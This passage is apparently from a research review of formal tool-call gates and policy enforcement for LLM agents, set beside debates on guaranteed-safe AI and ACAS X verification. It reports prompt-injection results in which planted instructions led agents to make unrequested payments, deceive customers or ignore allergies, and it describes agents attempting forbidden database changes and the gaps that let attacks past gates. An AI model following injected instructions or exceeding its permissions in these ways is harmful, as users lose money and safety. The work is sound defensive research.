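| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
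| Files and operating system | 22.2% → 3.0% | None | 5.3% → 0.0% |

Telecom lost nothing because its ordinary tasks rarely require a change to any record. Across all seven domains, agents solved 1,918 cases without the gate and failed them with it, and only 18 of these were in telecom. The researchers traced what went wrong in each:

- In 992 medical cases, LEANGUARD refused to let the agent register the patient, and most later steps then failed.
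- In 810 cases, the agent needed to make some other change for which it had no permission or approval.
- In 103 cases, a check failed for another reason, such as a tool whose effects LEANGUARD could not determine.
- In 13 cases, LEANGUARD never intervened, so the difference was chance.

Leaving out the medical domain, benign utility fell from 60.2% to 24.3% and direct attack success from 59.9% to 2.5%.

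No attacks succeeded in finance, which is unsurprising because the agent could not trade at all, even for its user. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat such results as an upper bound on the protection. Telecom better shows what a gate can do when its permissions suit the work, but it is only one domain, and one where permissions are easy to match to the work. A more informative test would repeat the attacks after giving each agent permission to make the changes its task needs.

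### Harm in the agent's replies

With LEANGUARD running, 289 DTap attacks still succeeded. The gate admitted no calls in 158 of them and only calls that read data in the other 131. The agents did harm through what they wrote, for example by misstating the amount of a bill or asking for passport details under a false pretext.

For customer-service and travel attacks that depend on the agent's reply alone, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. In the medical domain, five kinds of direct attack still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time, including attempts to manipulate a diagnosis or make the agent ignore an allergy. These results don't contradict LEANGUARD's theorem, which covers tool calls, but following bad advice may harm a patient more than an unauthorised entry in their record would.

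### Gaps in the rules or errors of the judge

The formal policy for τ²-bench covers only part of the written one, so Sankar and colleagues also used a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to check conversations for violations of the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with the gate and feedback. The same model was also one of those tested and simulated the customer.

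LEANGUARD had admitted every call in the 88 conversations flagged in the feedback runs. Either the formal rules missed something or the judge was wrong. The researchers sorted the 97 flagged calls by the reason for the disagreement:

| What the judge objected to | Calls | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent, although the gate had a confirmation on record | 38 | The judge, or the model that produced the confirmation |
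| A call that depended on facts the judge did not have | 22 | The judge |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 | The judge, since the written policy has no rule about this |
| A transfer to a human colleague | 11 | A gap in the formal rules |
| Missing consent where the formal policy does not require it | 7 | Possibly a gap in the formal rules |
| Other objections, including three to calls that only read data | 5 | Unclear |

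At least 36 of the 97 objections look like errors by the judge. In 18 of these, the judge objected to the agent switching on roaming, although the simulator had reported that the customer's phone was abroad. Another 11 to 18 objections look like real gaps. Counting cannot settle whether the largest group are errors or real gaps, because a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded an approval incorrectly.

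The 6.5% figure is a poor estimate of the remaining violations because it includes many false alarms and the audit did not look for violations the judge had missed.

### Gates that raise task success

In some settings, a gate helps the agent finish its work. The airline tools in τ²-bench carry out any well-formed call, even if the airline's policy forbids it. If an agent cancels a non-refundable booking, it receives no error message, the database is now wrong, and the task fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent in this way.

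Four short, handwritten gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether a call would change the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts at each of the 50 tasks. In a second experiment with 15 new attempts per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

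The gates cannot account for all of this gain. They refused at least one call in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points. This contributes 26/50 × 19.2, or about 10 points, to the overall gain of 12.4. The remaining 2.4 points come from tasks in which no gate refused a call, so they must be due to chance.

The gates also varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared refused calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 refusals by the baggage gate blocked calls that the reference solutions include. Their software also lets a call through if a gate crashes, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults.

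In retail, the tools already refuse many forbidden calls, so a gate adds less. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be chance, but one gate also had a bug that blocked corrected calls.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, found a similar difference between the two domains with a more elaborate gate called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a query language that can follow these links over any number of steps. For example, the rule

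Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Tainted(e′)

means that an event is tainted if it depends on another tainted event. A further rule can then refuse an email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted text and secret data, however indirectly.

Over four attempts at every airline and retail task, FORGE raised the average success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average rose by 6.8 percentage points on airline tasks, to 81.5%, but by only 1.1 points on retail tasks, to 87.4%. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points and Gemini lost 1.5.

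These gains are much smaller than FORGE's first published result. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, report that an earlier version of the FORGE paper used six selected tasks from the two domains, on which successful runs rose from 52 to 88 out of 90, a gain of 40 points, compared with about 7 and 1 on the full sets. Similarly, Reddy and colleagues' gates gained 30 points on eight tasks chosen for the kind of error that gates prevent, but 12.4 on all 50. Selected tasks can show that a gate works as intended, but they greatly exaggerate how often it will help.

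### The cost of blocking prompt injection

On AgentDojo, FORGE prevents more harm but has greater drawbacks. Palumbo and colleagues used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark. With this defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. The researchers then used FORGE to enforce two policies.

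The first policy follows FIDES and blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. It cut attack success to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The second policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where the action's target came from. Attack success was 0.9%, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. In this comparison, the more precise rules recovered over half of the tasks lost under the first policy, with almost no loss of protection. Most of the attacks that the benchmark counted as successes under the second policy had actually been blocked. Correcting for this lowers the rate to 0.2%, and all of those attacks succeeded through the agent's final reply.

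*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) instead has a language model write new rules for each request. If a user wants a summary of recent emails, the rules might allow the agent to read emails but not send them. The model can propose changes to the rules after each tool result, and an SMT solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones refused. If they would, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

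In the main experiment, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user, so these results don't rely on the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

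Yu and colleagues reran the automatic version of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B, an open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but benign utility also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. An earlier version of the Progent paper had reported a much smaller drop in utility across all of AgentDojo, from 79.4% to 76.3%.

All 16 remaining successes came from payment or refund tasks in which the user had not named the recipient's account, so rules based only on the request could not specify the right account. In other tasks, the rules were too narrow for the agent to do what the user wanted.

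The rerun is evidence that Progent's results depend on the model and the tasks, but it does not contradict the original experiment. Yu and colleagues used a different model and 16 ordinary tasks from only one of the four areas, and they compared Progent with a gate of their own. Their 95% confidence interval for the loss of utility is 4 to 31 points.

### The results side by side

The table gives each result without and with the gate. For studies that did not count violations or attacks, the table shows how often the gate blocked something.

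| Experiment | Model | Benchmark | Protection | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, LEANGUARD with feedback | Five Qwen models | τ²-bench | Forbidden calls carried out: at least 33 → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| The same, read-only | Five Qwen models | DTap, seven domains | Direct attacks: 57.9% → 5.9%; indirect: 22.3% → 3.8% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Reddy and colleagues, four gates | GPT-4o mini | τ²-bench airline | Refusals in 83 of 250 runs | 29.6% → 42.0% |
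| The same | GPT-5.2 | τ²-bench airline | Refusals in 43 of 250 runs | 61.2% → 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, FORGE | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ²-bench airline | Refusals for 33 of 150 pairs of task and model | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| The same | The same three | τ²-bench retail | Refusals for 72 of 342 pairs | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| The same, second AgentDojo policy | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | Attacks: 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
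| Shi and colleagues, Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | Attacks: 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, rerun of Progent | Gemma 4 26B | AgentDojo banking | Attacks: 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the systems, because attack success rates without any defence differed between experiments even with the same model and benchmark. For GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the rate was 39.9% in the Progent experiment and 25.2% in the FORGE experiment.

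### Guaranteed zeros and measured effects

LEANGUARD's zero in the first row is true by construction, because the gate runs only the calls that its rules admit and the researchers used the same rules to count forbidden calls. The experiment also exposed faults in the surrounding software, which stopped 72 calls but let no forbidden call run. A larger experiment would add little evidence beyond the theorem.

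The same caution applies to Sankar and colleagues' comparison of LEANGUARD with other systems. Forbidden calls took effect in 2.0% of τ²-bench conversations without a gate, 2.6% with Progent and 1.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a language model to check calls. Neither difference from 2.0% is statistically significant. LEANGUARD was certain to score zero because its own rules define which calls count as forbidden. Progent derives its rules from the customer's request, so there was little reason to expect it to enforce the store's policy.

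The other results in the table, including the reduction in successful attacks and the number of tasks completed, are measurements. They could change with another model or set of tasks, or even just another run.

Chance affects results more when each agent attempts a task only once. Qwen3.8-27B solved 75.9% of the τ²-bench tasks with bare refusals and 71.2% with feedback. It solved 43 tasks only with bare refusals, but in 35 of these it received no refusal in the feedback run, so it failed them because the conversations went differently, not because of the feedback. Repeated attempts reduce this problem, but don't show how well a gate would work on unfamiliar tasks. Reddy and colleagues, for instance, tested their gates on the same 50 tasks throughout.

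Missing results add to the uncertainty on DTap. About 10% of runs without the gate and 14% with it have no score, mostly because the conversation became too long for the model or the benchmark's judge failed. Sankar and colleagues also had to leave out many cases that needed other software, including 505 of the 600 in finance.

### Adaptive attackers and stronger models

Most of these experiments use a fixed set of attacks. DTap's developers refined their attacks against a stand-in agent, but not against LEANGUARD. A real attacker could study the gate first and keep trying.

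Such an attacker still couldn't make LEANGUARD admit a call that its rules forbid, as long as the gate's input is accurate. The attacker would have to exploit the parts that the proof doesn't cover, such as missing rules, wrong facts or the text of a reply. Fixed attacks are least informative about these parts, because nobody designed them to find a particular gate's weaknesses.

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack designed to target Progent, again approving every expansion automatically. The attack success rate rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but a determined attacker could try many other methods, and Tether needed several repairs before it withstood a model's attacks.

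There is somewhat more evidence on stronger models. FORGE's τ²-bench results come from three models that were near the frontier when tested. Reddy and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 still tried to make forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs, and that their gates raised its success by 10.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 20.8). They did not repeat this experiment.

Some newer models resist prompt injection well without a gate, which leaves a gate fewer attacks to stop. In the Progent experiments, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 on its own, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

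Results from small models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. Without LEANGUARD, direct DTap attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest Qwen model, 74.4% against the 9-billion-parameter model and 40.3% against the largest. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against the smallest model and 37.0% against the 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model also completed only 20.2% of ordinary DTap tasks, so it may often have been too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions. A more capable model may recognise more attacks but also be better at carrying out those it misses.

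## How often the formal rules are wrong

Before anyone can prove that a gate enforces its rules, someone has to translate a written policy into formal rules. A few studies have measured how often these rules differ from what the policy's author meant.

### From a written policy to a handful of rules

The most detailed measurements come from NOMOS, the gate that Yu and colleagues compared with Progent. NOMOS is a compiler that takes a written policy and produces rules for a tool-call gate. Each rule has a condition, a list of tools and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks the tools while its condition is true, and a "precondition" blocks them until its condition becomes true. The compiler makes four passes:

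1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to propose rules for each clause. The model has to choose its conditions from a fixed list that a person prepared. It goes through the policy five times, because its answers vary.
3. RESOLVE compares each proposed rule with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also merges duplicates and drops rules that too few of the five attempts produced.
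4. MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

Only EXTRACT uses a language model, which was Gemma 4 26B in the main experiments. The table shows what happened to EXTRACT's proposals for two τ²-bench policies.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules | 79 | 53 |
| Fault: blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Fault: demands the user's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
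| Fault: depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Fault: waits for something that no tool can do | 5 | 0 |
| Fault: covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in the final gate | 10 | 5 |

(The columns add up to more than the number of proposals because RESOLVE repaired some faulty rules and kept them.)

Only 10 of 79 proposals survived for the airline and 5 of 53 for retail, but these counts understate how well the language model did. Most of the others were duplicates, as expected after five passes over the same text. 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the retail proposals had a structural fault.

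When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work properly.

### A rule that blocks its own solution

The retail policy says that the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by looking up their user ID by email or by name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool while the customer is unauthenticated. If a gate enforced it, every conversation would go like this:

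1. The customer asks for a refund. The agent doesn't know yet who they are.
2. The agent calls the tool that finds a user by email. The gate refuses, because the customer is unauthenticated.
3. The agent tries the lookup by name and zip code, and the gate refuses for the same reason.
4. No other tool can authenticate anyone, so the gate refuses every call until the customer gives up.

An SMT solver could prove that this gate never lets an unauthenticated customer change an order, but the proof would be as unhelpful as a proof that the stalled steel-rolling program never made a slab too thin.

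RESOLVE finds the problem with a table that lists, for each condition, the tools that can change it. If T is the set of tools that a rule blocks and E is the set of tools that can lift the block, RESOLVE replaces T with

T \ E.

Here it removes the two lookup tools, and the rule still applies to ten others. If the table lists tools for a condition but the agent has none of them, RESOLVE rejects the rule altogether.

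A stronger language model doesn't remove the need for these checks. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model propose the airline rules, one rule required authentication, although the airline agent has no tool for authenticating anyone. The rule covered all 14 tools and would have blocked every call. The gate dropped it when loading the rules.

The deadlock check also has a gap, because it examines one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues constructed a pair of rules that passes the check even though each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

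### Replaying old conversations

A workable rule can still be wrong. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

To catch such rules, NOMOS checks which calls each rule would have refused in recorded conversations where an agent completed its task without a gate. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it makes sense, and would have refused none of that tool's 44 calls. NOMOS flags a combination of rule and tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the tool's calls, so an engineer can remove the rule from one tool and keep it on another.

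Like Tether's fuzzing, this is a test, not a proof. It can't find rules that are too weak, because they refuse too little, and it can miss rules that are too strict. It flagged none of the airline rules, though one was wrong. Under the airline's policy, basic economy flights cannot be modified, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin. A single tool handles both changes, so the rule also blocked cabin upgrades. A review of sampled refusals found at least four wrongful ones.

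Yu and colleagues had also written airline rules by hand, and these contained the same mistake. On the recorded conversations, the handwritten rules refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused. Comparing two formal versions of a policy can reveal errors, but not a misreading that both share.

### The missing refund rule

The handwritten rules served mainly to count violations independently of the gate. With Gemma 4 26B as the agent, the share of database changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) without the gate to 2.6% (3 of 116) with it. In retail it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). The average success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% on retail tasks, though either change could be due to chance.

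This is a large improvement, but its size depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline's rate without the gate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%.

Yu and colleagues then checked the checker. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on a sample of calls, and it disagreed with the handwritten rules on 77 of 159. The transcripts showed that Claude was wrong in 30 of these cases. Another 43 were matters of interpretation, one remained unresolved, and 3 were violations that the handwritten rules had missed. (LEANGUARD's audit also found a mixture of judging errors and real gaps.)

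One of the missed violations was a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. People had written the rules specifically to count violations, but they left out where a refund may go. After they added this rule and one about exchanging an item for itself, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

The compiled gate has no rule about where refunds go either. If a customer had logged in, confirmed the refund and received the tablet, the gate's five retail rules would allow the refund to gift card G. The two missing rules account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. The compiler had proposed rules for only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and a gate does not indicate when a rule is missing.

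### Payments that the attacker caused but did not receive

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page for each of its four areas. The banking page became three rules:

- The agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history.
- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may change something only if the user asked for a change.

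No attack succeeded on the banking tasks, whereas a few had got past Progent on the same tasks. The agent tried to pay the attacker or set the attacker's password in 122 of 288 attacked runs, and the gate stopped it every time.

However, in 8 of the 288 runs the planted instruction made the agent send money to somebody. The attacker had asked for a transfer that mentioned the account number of the user's recent dinner companion, and the agent usually paid the companion. AgentDojo's scoring doesn't count this as a successful attack because the attacker received nothing. These transfers totalled $710. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost $41,250. Of this, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

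Yu and colleagues say that the policy permits these payments. Its sentence about recipients does permit them, but the same page forbids any change that the user did not request in their own messages. The code behind the third rule treats every payment to a known payee as requested, so the rule is weaker than the sentence it came from. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested this.

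In the other areas, the exact wording of a condition mattered a lot. One condition looked for an argument named "recipient", but the email tool's argument is named "recipients". The rule therefore never applied to emails, and 7.7% of attacks on office tasks succeeded, about as many as without a gate. A further check now finds such mismatches and substitutes a broader condition, which requires the user to have named whatever the agent is about to change or contact. The table gives the final results.

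| Area | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

On Slack, people often want the agent to act on something it hasn't read yet, such as a link that a colleague posted. The rule can't distinguish that link from an attacker's, so it blocks both. The policy writers also knew what the attacks were, and they have not released the compiler, so it would be worth testing whether someone else's policies perform as well.

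### Proving code against a contract from the same source

A more formal approach is to generate code for each policy and prove that it satisfies a contract. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a request in plain English. A language model writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and separately writes the preconditions and postconditions that the function should satisfy. It then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, another component picks the most plausible answers. After automatically generated tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

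{P} policy {Q},

where P and Q are the generated conditions. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work and tries again.

As in NESYRO, the code and the contract can share a mistake. Suppose a company wants its agent to email only addresses at acme.com. The function allows any address that ends in "acme.com", and the contract requires every allowed address to end in "acme.com". Nagini can prove that the function satisfies the contract, but the agent could still email thief@notacme.com. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking that the contract matches what they want.

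VeriGuard stopped every attack in ASB, which was also used to test Progent, with all four language models tried. This is little evidence that the proofs helped, because a plain language-model guard, with no code and no proof, also stopped every attack. When the researchers added the parts of VeriGuard one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added formal verification. VeriGuard's advantage over the plain guard was that the agent completed more of its tasks, 63.3% compared with 40.2% when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

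Two other benchmarks measure whether the finished policies make the right decisions. The policies made no errors on access to hospital databases. On a set of web tasks with rules about who may do what, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but the rules allowed about 9% of the actions it blocked. The errors could come from the generated policy or from the language model that fills in the function's arguments at run time, since the proof doesn't rule out mistakes in either.

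### Error rates in translation

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests only the translation of English descriptions into PDDL planning problems. GPT-4o wrote well-formed PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its problems were equivalent to the correct one. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. If a PDDL problem puts the water in the wrong room, a verified plan validator will still approve a plan that solves that problem.

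GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. The survey gives most of the field's main findings its lowest certainty rating because each rests on only one or two studies. Even so, the gap between syntactic and semantic accuracy is too large to ignore.

Temporal logic shows a similar gap. Leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but the survey found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It found 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas should mention, and its mistakes were mostly in how it combined them. It misread the word "unless", for example. Suppose a requirement says that the brake stays on unless the pilot releases it. Two possible translations are:

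- brake **W** release
- **G** (¬release → brake)

The first formula requires the brake to stay on until the pilot presses the release button, and allows it to be off from then on. The second requires the brake to be on whenever the pilot is not pressing the button, so it would have to come back on as soon as the pilot let go. An engineer who skims the second formula could easily accept it.

Shorter requirements aren't always easier to translate correctly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models usually succeed within a few attempts if a requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span. A simple-looking requirement about receiving a message, checking it and correcting errors proved harder, because the text doesn't state how these steps relate. One wrong formula closely resembled a correct one.

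There is less evidence about rules for tool calls. Yu and colleagues describe work by Mondl and colleagues, who translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, and use Cedar's analyser to find rules that conflict or have no effect. Winston and colleagues translate policies into SMT constraints with human guidance. As far as Yu and colleagues know, neither group has reported how often each kind of error occurs. Yu and colleagues also cite figures for AgentSpec, another rule language, in which rules written by a language model for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. These rules were rarely wrong when they applied, but they missed almost three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

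Asking the user about ambiguous wording and breaking long requirements into parts both reduce errors, but neither proves that the final formula is right.

### Could a whole AI system have a safety proof?

So far the rules have concerned agents with a few dozen tools. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something far more ambitious for powerful AI systems. Their approach has three components:

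- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that produces checkable evidence, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the strongest guarantees people hope for are unachievable. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the present state of the world for a strong proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Some proposals would require a proof that a piece of DNA is harmless, but biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

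One answer is that the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a research programme in this area, points out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but the limit still depends on the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε if the model is accurate, and the probability that the model is inaccurate is δ. Then all one can conclude is

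P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the total is about 1%, and improving the proof will hardly change it. Dickson's objection is about δ, which the proof can't reduce.

A cautious world model could avoid this problem by covering every outcome that might occur, as the sound abstractions behind shields do. But a model that allows too many outcomes makes every action look dangerous. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by some of the proposal's authors, one reader calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful. Another asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. An AI system that talks to people can influence them, so the model would have to cover every way they might respond.

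Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, answers differently in the comments on Dickson's post. He argues that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He also disputes the claim about physics, arguing that the known fundamental laws cover practically everything that happens in everyday life. Other commenters reply that knowing the laws is not enough, because nobody can derive in detail how water freezes from quantum field theory alone, and engineers rely on approximations and measurements specific to each problem. Before a proof could use an approximation, someone would have to state how far off it can be, and nobody can do that for most of biology.

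Another commenter shows that the difficulty arises even in software that has nothing to do with biology. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because the specification would have to describe everything that could go wrong in every system the program might reach. It is therefore much easier to prove that software is protected from outside systems than to prove that it won't harm them.

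Omohundro's own priority, protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, is closer to the tractable problem. One example is proving that a device can't leak its cryptographic keys. AI systems could write both the designs and the proofs, and a small trusted program would check them. Omohundro expected AI to become good enough at proofs for this, and that prediction has held up well, since Claude models wrote almost all of the Isabelle code in Wang and Abdulaziz's latest extension. Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to build verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

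The critics have the better case on the strongest claims. Two separate attempts to formalise a short retail policy failed to capture its rule on where refunds may go, and a specification of acceptable effects on the world would be far longer and harder to test. The defenders are more convincing about software and machines designed to be verifiable.

### What became of the Safeguarded AI programme

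The largest test of these ideas was supposed to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 proposal. The plan was to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" by showing that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains.

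In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme has since dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI models. General models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this went to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

The programme later also cancelled its second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

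According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects will share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The first round of physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion.

ARIA doesn't attribute any of this to the critics' arguments, and Ammann still lists power grids and medical devices among the later goals. But the programme has moved to the area where an accurate model is easiest to get, and where even Hatfield-Dodds expects verification to be useful.

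The revised thesis also addresses wrong specifications. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme's funding therefore goes to tools that help people review both, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Other tools would compare observations with the world model while a system runs and raise an alarm if they no longer match. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

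## Evidence from systems in use

Formal methods have a longer record in aviation and cloud computing than in AI agents. Specifications in those fields are also easier to write than the one ARIA's original gatekeepers needed. In aviation, two aircraft must not come too close, and in cloud computing, only permitted users may open a file.

### Safe regions for aircraft collision avoidance

All large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration designed its successor, ACAS X, which chooses its advice from a table of scores. An optimiser computed the scores from the probabilities of different aircraft movements, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. Engineers didn't pick the individual scores, and there are too many for anyone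 to read, so the table is about as hard to check directly as a neural policy.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team on a version of the table called run 13. For each advisory, they defined a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near-collision. A near-collision means the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

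Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft in feet, h its height above one's own starting altitude, and c the speed at which the horizontal gap closes. Let n(t) be the height gained after t seconds by a pilot who does the minimum the advisory requires, which is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the climb rate reaches 1,500 feet per minute. The situation is in the safe region if, at every time t,

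|r − ct| > 500 or h < n(t) − 100.

Either the aircraft are far enough apart horizontally, or the other one is more than 100 feet below. Climbing faster than the minimum only widens the vertical gap.

The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that no near-collision happens as long as every advisory satisfies its condition. They also proved that the condition has an equivalent formula without the variable t, so a computer could check each table entry with a little arithmetic, without simulating the flight.

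The table has 648,591,384,375 points. For a pilot who takes three seconds to react, 97.7% of them were either safe or had no provably safe advisory available. In the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, the table gave an advisory outside its safe region although a provably safe one existed.

In one of these cases, the advice creates the danger. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second, so it reaches zero after about 22 seconds. If neither pilot reacts, the aircraft cross in altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when the horizontal gap reaches zero. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off about 155 feet higher, and the other aircraft is within 70 feet of that altitude when the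 gap reaches zero. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. The proof assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a second set of verified regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14% of the table. The researchers turned some of them into test encounters for the developers, who had already found a similar "do not climb" fault through simulation.

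These percentages count points in a table, and the designers spaced the points more closely around dangerous situations, so the percentages don't measure the risk per flight. The proof also assumes perfect sensors and straight horizontal flight. The comparison covered only the stored points, but ACAS X interpolates between them, so Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test and not a verification. Still, it gave the developers specific faults to fix before the system entered service. The researchers also discussed with the developers whether to check each advisory in flight and replace any that fell outside its safe region, which would have turned the regions into a shield.

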